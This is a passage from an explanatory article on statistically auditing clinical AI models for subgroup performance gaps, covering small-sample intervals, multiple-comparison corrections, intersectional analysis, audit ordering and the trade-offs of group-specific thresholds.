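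The simple formula for the margin of error fails for very small groups. If a model detects all ten cases in a group, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which runs from 72% to 100% in this case.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that when a group is too small, even the most extreme result cannot be statistically significant. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject every member of a group of four about 6% of the time by chance, so no result for that group can be significant at the 5% level.

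An auditor should therefore report small groups as unresolved rather than passed. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in a subgroup and detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and about 95% when it had 120. For groups too small to test reliably, the paper suggests collecting more data, combining similar groups or looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how it makes decisions.

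Showing that a gap is small takes more data than showing that a large one exists. The auditor sets a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and accepts the groups as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. With a five-point margin and 80% sensitivity, the test needs about 350 positive cases per group, even if the two measured sensitivities are identical.

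A pass-or-fail verdict can change for trivial reasons when the result is close to the limit. *Same Model, Different People* reran the same models with different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the limit of 0.05 changed, while none of the 43 verdicts whose interval excluded the limit changed. An audit can avoid such reversals by giving a verdict only when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit.

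### Many comparisons and intersections

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If the model treats everyone equally and the tests are independent, testing the 60 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity from the earlier example at the 5% level will produce three significant gaps on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

Auditors commonly correct for multiple tests in one of three ways. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The Holm method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and divides 5% by the number of tests for the first, by one fewer for the second, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Both methods keep the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Lotfinia and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports. It uses the same order, but sets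 each p-value's limit at 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests, and accepts every p-value up to the last one that meets its limit. The table applies all three methods to five invented p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
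| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Gaps reported | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to find. With a Bonferroni correction for 60 groups, the margin of error for a group with 50 positive cases grows from 11 percentage points to 19. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on known risks, and treat the rest as exploratory.

Combinations of attributes still need testing, because testing one attribute at a time can miss a group for which the model fails. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 85% for White men, 80% for White women, 80% for Black men and 60% for Black women. If the effects of race and sex were additive, sensitivity for Black women would be 75%, so 15 points of their 25-point gap with White men are specific to the combination.

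The comparison group affects the result too. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each subgroup with everyone else. Sutariya and Petersen compare each subgroup with people who differ in every attribute that defines it, so they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. Both approaches need far fewer tests than comparing every pair of groups. But neither can show whether a gap comes from age, sex or their combination, so an auditor who finds a gap should next compare women under 25 with older women and with men under 25.

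### An ordered audit

An audit should begin with a written list of groups, harms, measures and acceptable margins, before anyone sees the results. Roy and colleagues choose the measure according to what happens after an error. When predictions of hospital readmission are used to decide who gets extra support at home, they prioritize missed cases, because missing a high-risk patient can lead to a preventable death, whereas a false alarm mainly wastes nurses' time. For a sepsis alarm, they compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because staff who receive too many alarms start to ignore them. For a filter that deletes toxic comments, the false positive rate may matter most, because a false positive silences someone.

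The auditor then assembles test cases and counts the positive ones in each group. No patient should appear in both the fine-tuning and test data. Overlap with the pretraining corpus also matters and is easy to miss. Lotfinia and colleagues found that one public encoder had been pretrained on 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images. Their conclusions held without that encoder, but such overlap might change the conclusions of a smaller audit.

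The auditor starts within each site by comparing the groups' AUROC, then their error rates at the planned threshold. If the groups also differ in age or in how staff take the images, the auditor should repeat the comparison among similar patients where there are enough of them. It also helps to check calibration, meaning whether patients with the same score are equally likely to be sick in every group.

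If there is a gap, the auditor can look for its source by fine-tuning other encoders in the same way on the same data, with several runs each. One should be pretrained on data with a different demographic mix, as with the London and Shanghai eye models, and another should start from random weights. If the gap changes with the encoder, it depends at least partly on pretraining, though not necessarily on the demographic mix. If it stays the same, it probably comes from the labels, the task or the test data, unless all the encoders share a skew.

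In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, Zoellin, Merk and György (2026) fine-tuned 34 encoders on 39 eye-image tasks, using the same procedure and three seeds for each. The encoders had been pretrained on eye images, ordinary photographs or tissue slides, yet all had similar age and sex gaps. This suggests that the gaps come mainly from the labelled data or the tasks. But the study divided patients only at age 60, so it could have missed a problem confined to people under 40, like the one in the London eye model. It also found that low-compute tests on frozen features were unreliable substitutes for full fine-tuning, so an auditor should adapt each encoder the way the final system will.

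The results of these tests suggest which repair to try first.

| Result within a site | Effect of swapping the encoder | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Similar AUROC, different error rates | Little or none | Check calibration, then adjust scores or thresholds |
| Similar AUROC, different error rates | Gap changes | Compare encoders at their own planned thresholds, then adjust |
| Lower AUROC in one group | Gap shrinks | Use the better encoder, or retrain more of the current one with labelled cases from the group |
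| Lower AUROC in one group | Little or none | Check the group's labels and collect more cases |
| Too few cases to tell | Not informative | Collect more data, and limit use for that group until then |

The auditor should repeat the test on new patients after any repair, because a threshold or encoder chosen using one test set will look better on that set than elsewhere.

### Objections to group-specific thresholds

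Changing thresholds takes little effort and no retraining. Roy and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each group reduced the error-rate gap in all 48 of their test runs, while recalibrating each group's scores reduced it in only 19. However, they used synthetic patients, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any threshold method.

One objection to separate thresholds is that they may treat people with the same risk differently, depending on how common the disease is in each group. In the earlier example, suppose 10% of group A has the disease. The table gives the risk of disease at the threshold for two possible rates in group B.

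| Disease rate in B | Risk in A at a score of 1.0 | Risk in B at a score of 1.0 | Risk in B at a score of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| 17% | 14% | 14% | 23% |

If the disease is equally common in both groups, a score of 1.0 means a lower risk in B than in A, and raising B's threshold to 1.4 means that patients with the same risk are treated the same way. But if 17% of B has the disease, a score of 1.0 means the same risk in both groups. Raising B's threshold would then deny follow-up to some patients in B whose risk is above 20%, while patients in A would get it at 14%. In that case, the hospital can't have both equal error rates and equal treatment of patients with the same risk, and it has to decide which matters more.

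Equalising error rates can also make one group worse off without helping the other. Raising B's threshold from 1.0 to 1.4 lowers its sensitivity from 82% to 69%, so the model misses 13 more of every 100 sick patients in B and finds no more in A. Lowering A's threshold to 0.6 would instead raise A's sensitivity to 82%, but also its false positive rate from 16% to 27%. The choice between the two should depend on the harms chosen at the start of the audit.

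Separate thresholds also require data on each person's group, which is often missing from the records, and some people belong to more than one group. The law may also forbid such thresholds. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment-related tests. A threshold based on a few dozen positive cases can also be so imprecise that it creates a new gap.

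A hospital can sometimes avoid these problems by basing the threshold on the cause of the shift in scores. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. To choose a threshold, the system needs only the view, not the patient's race.
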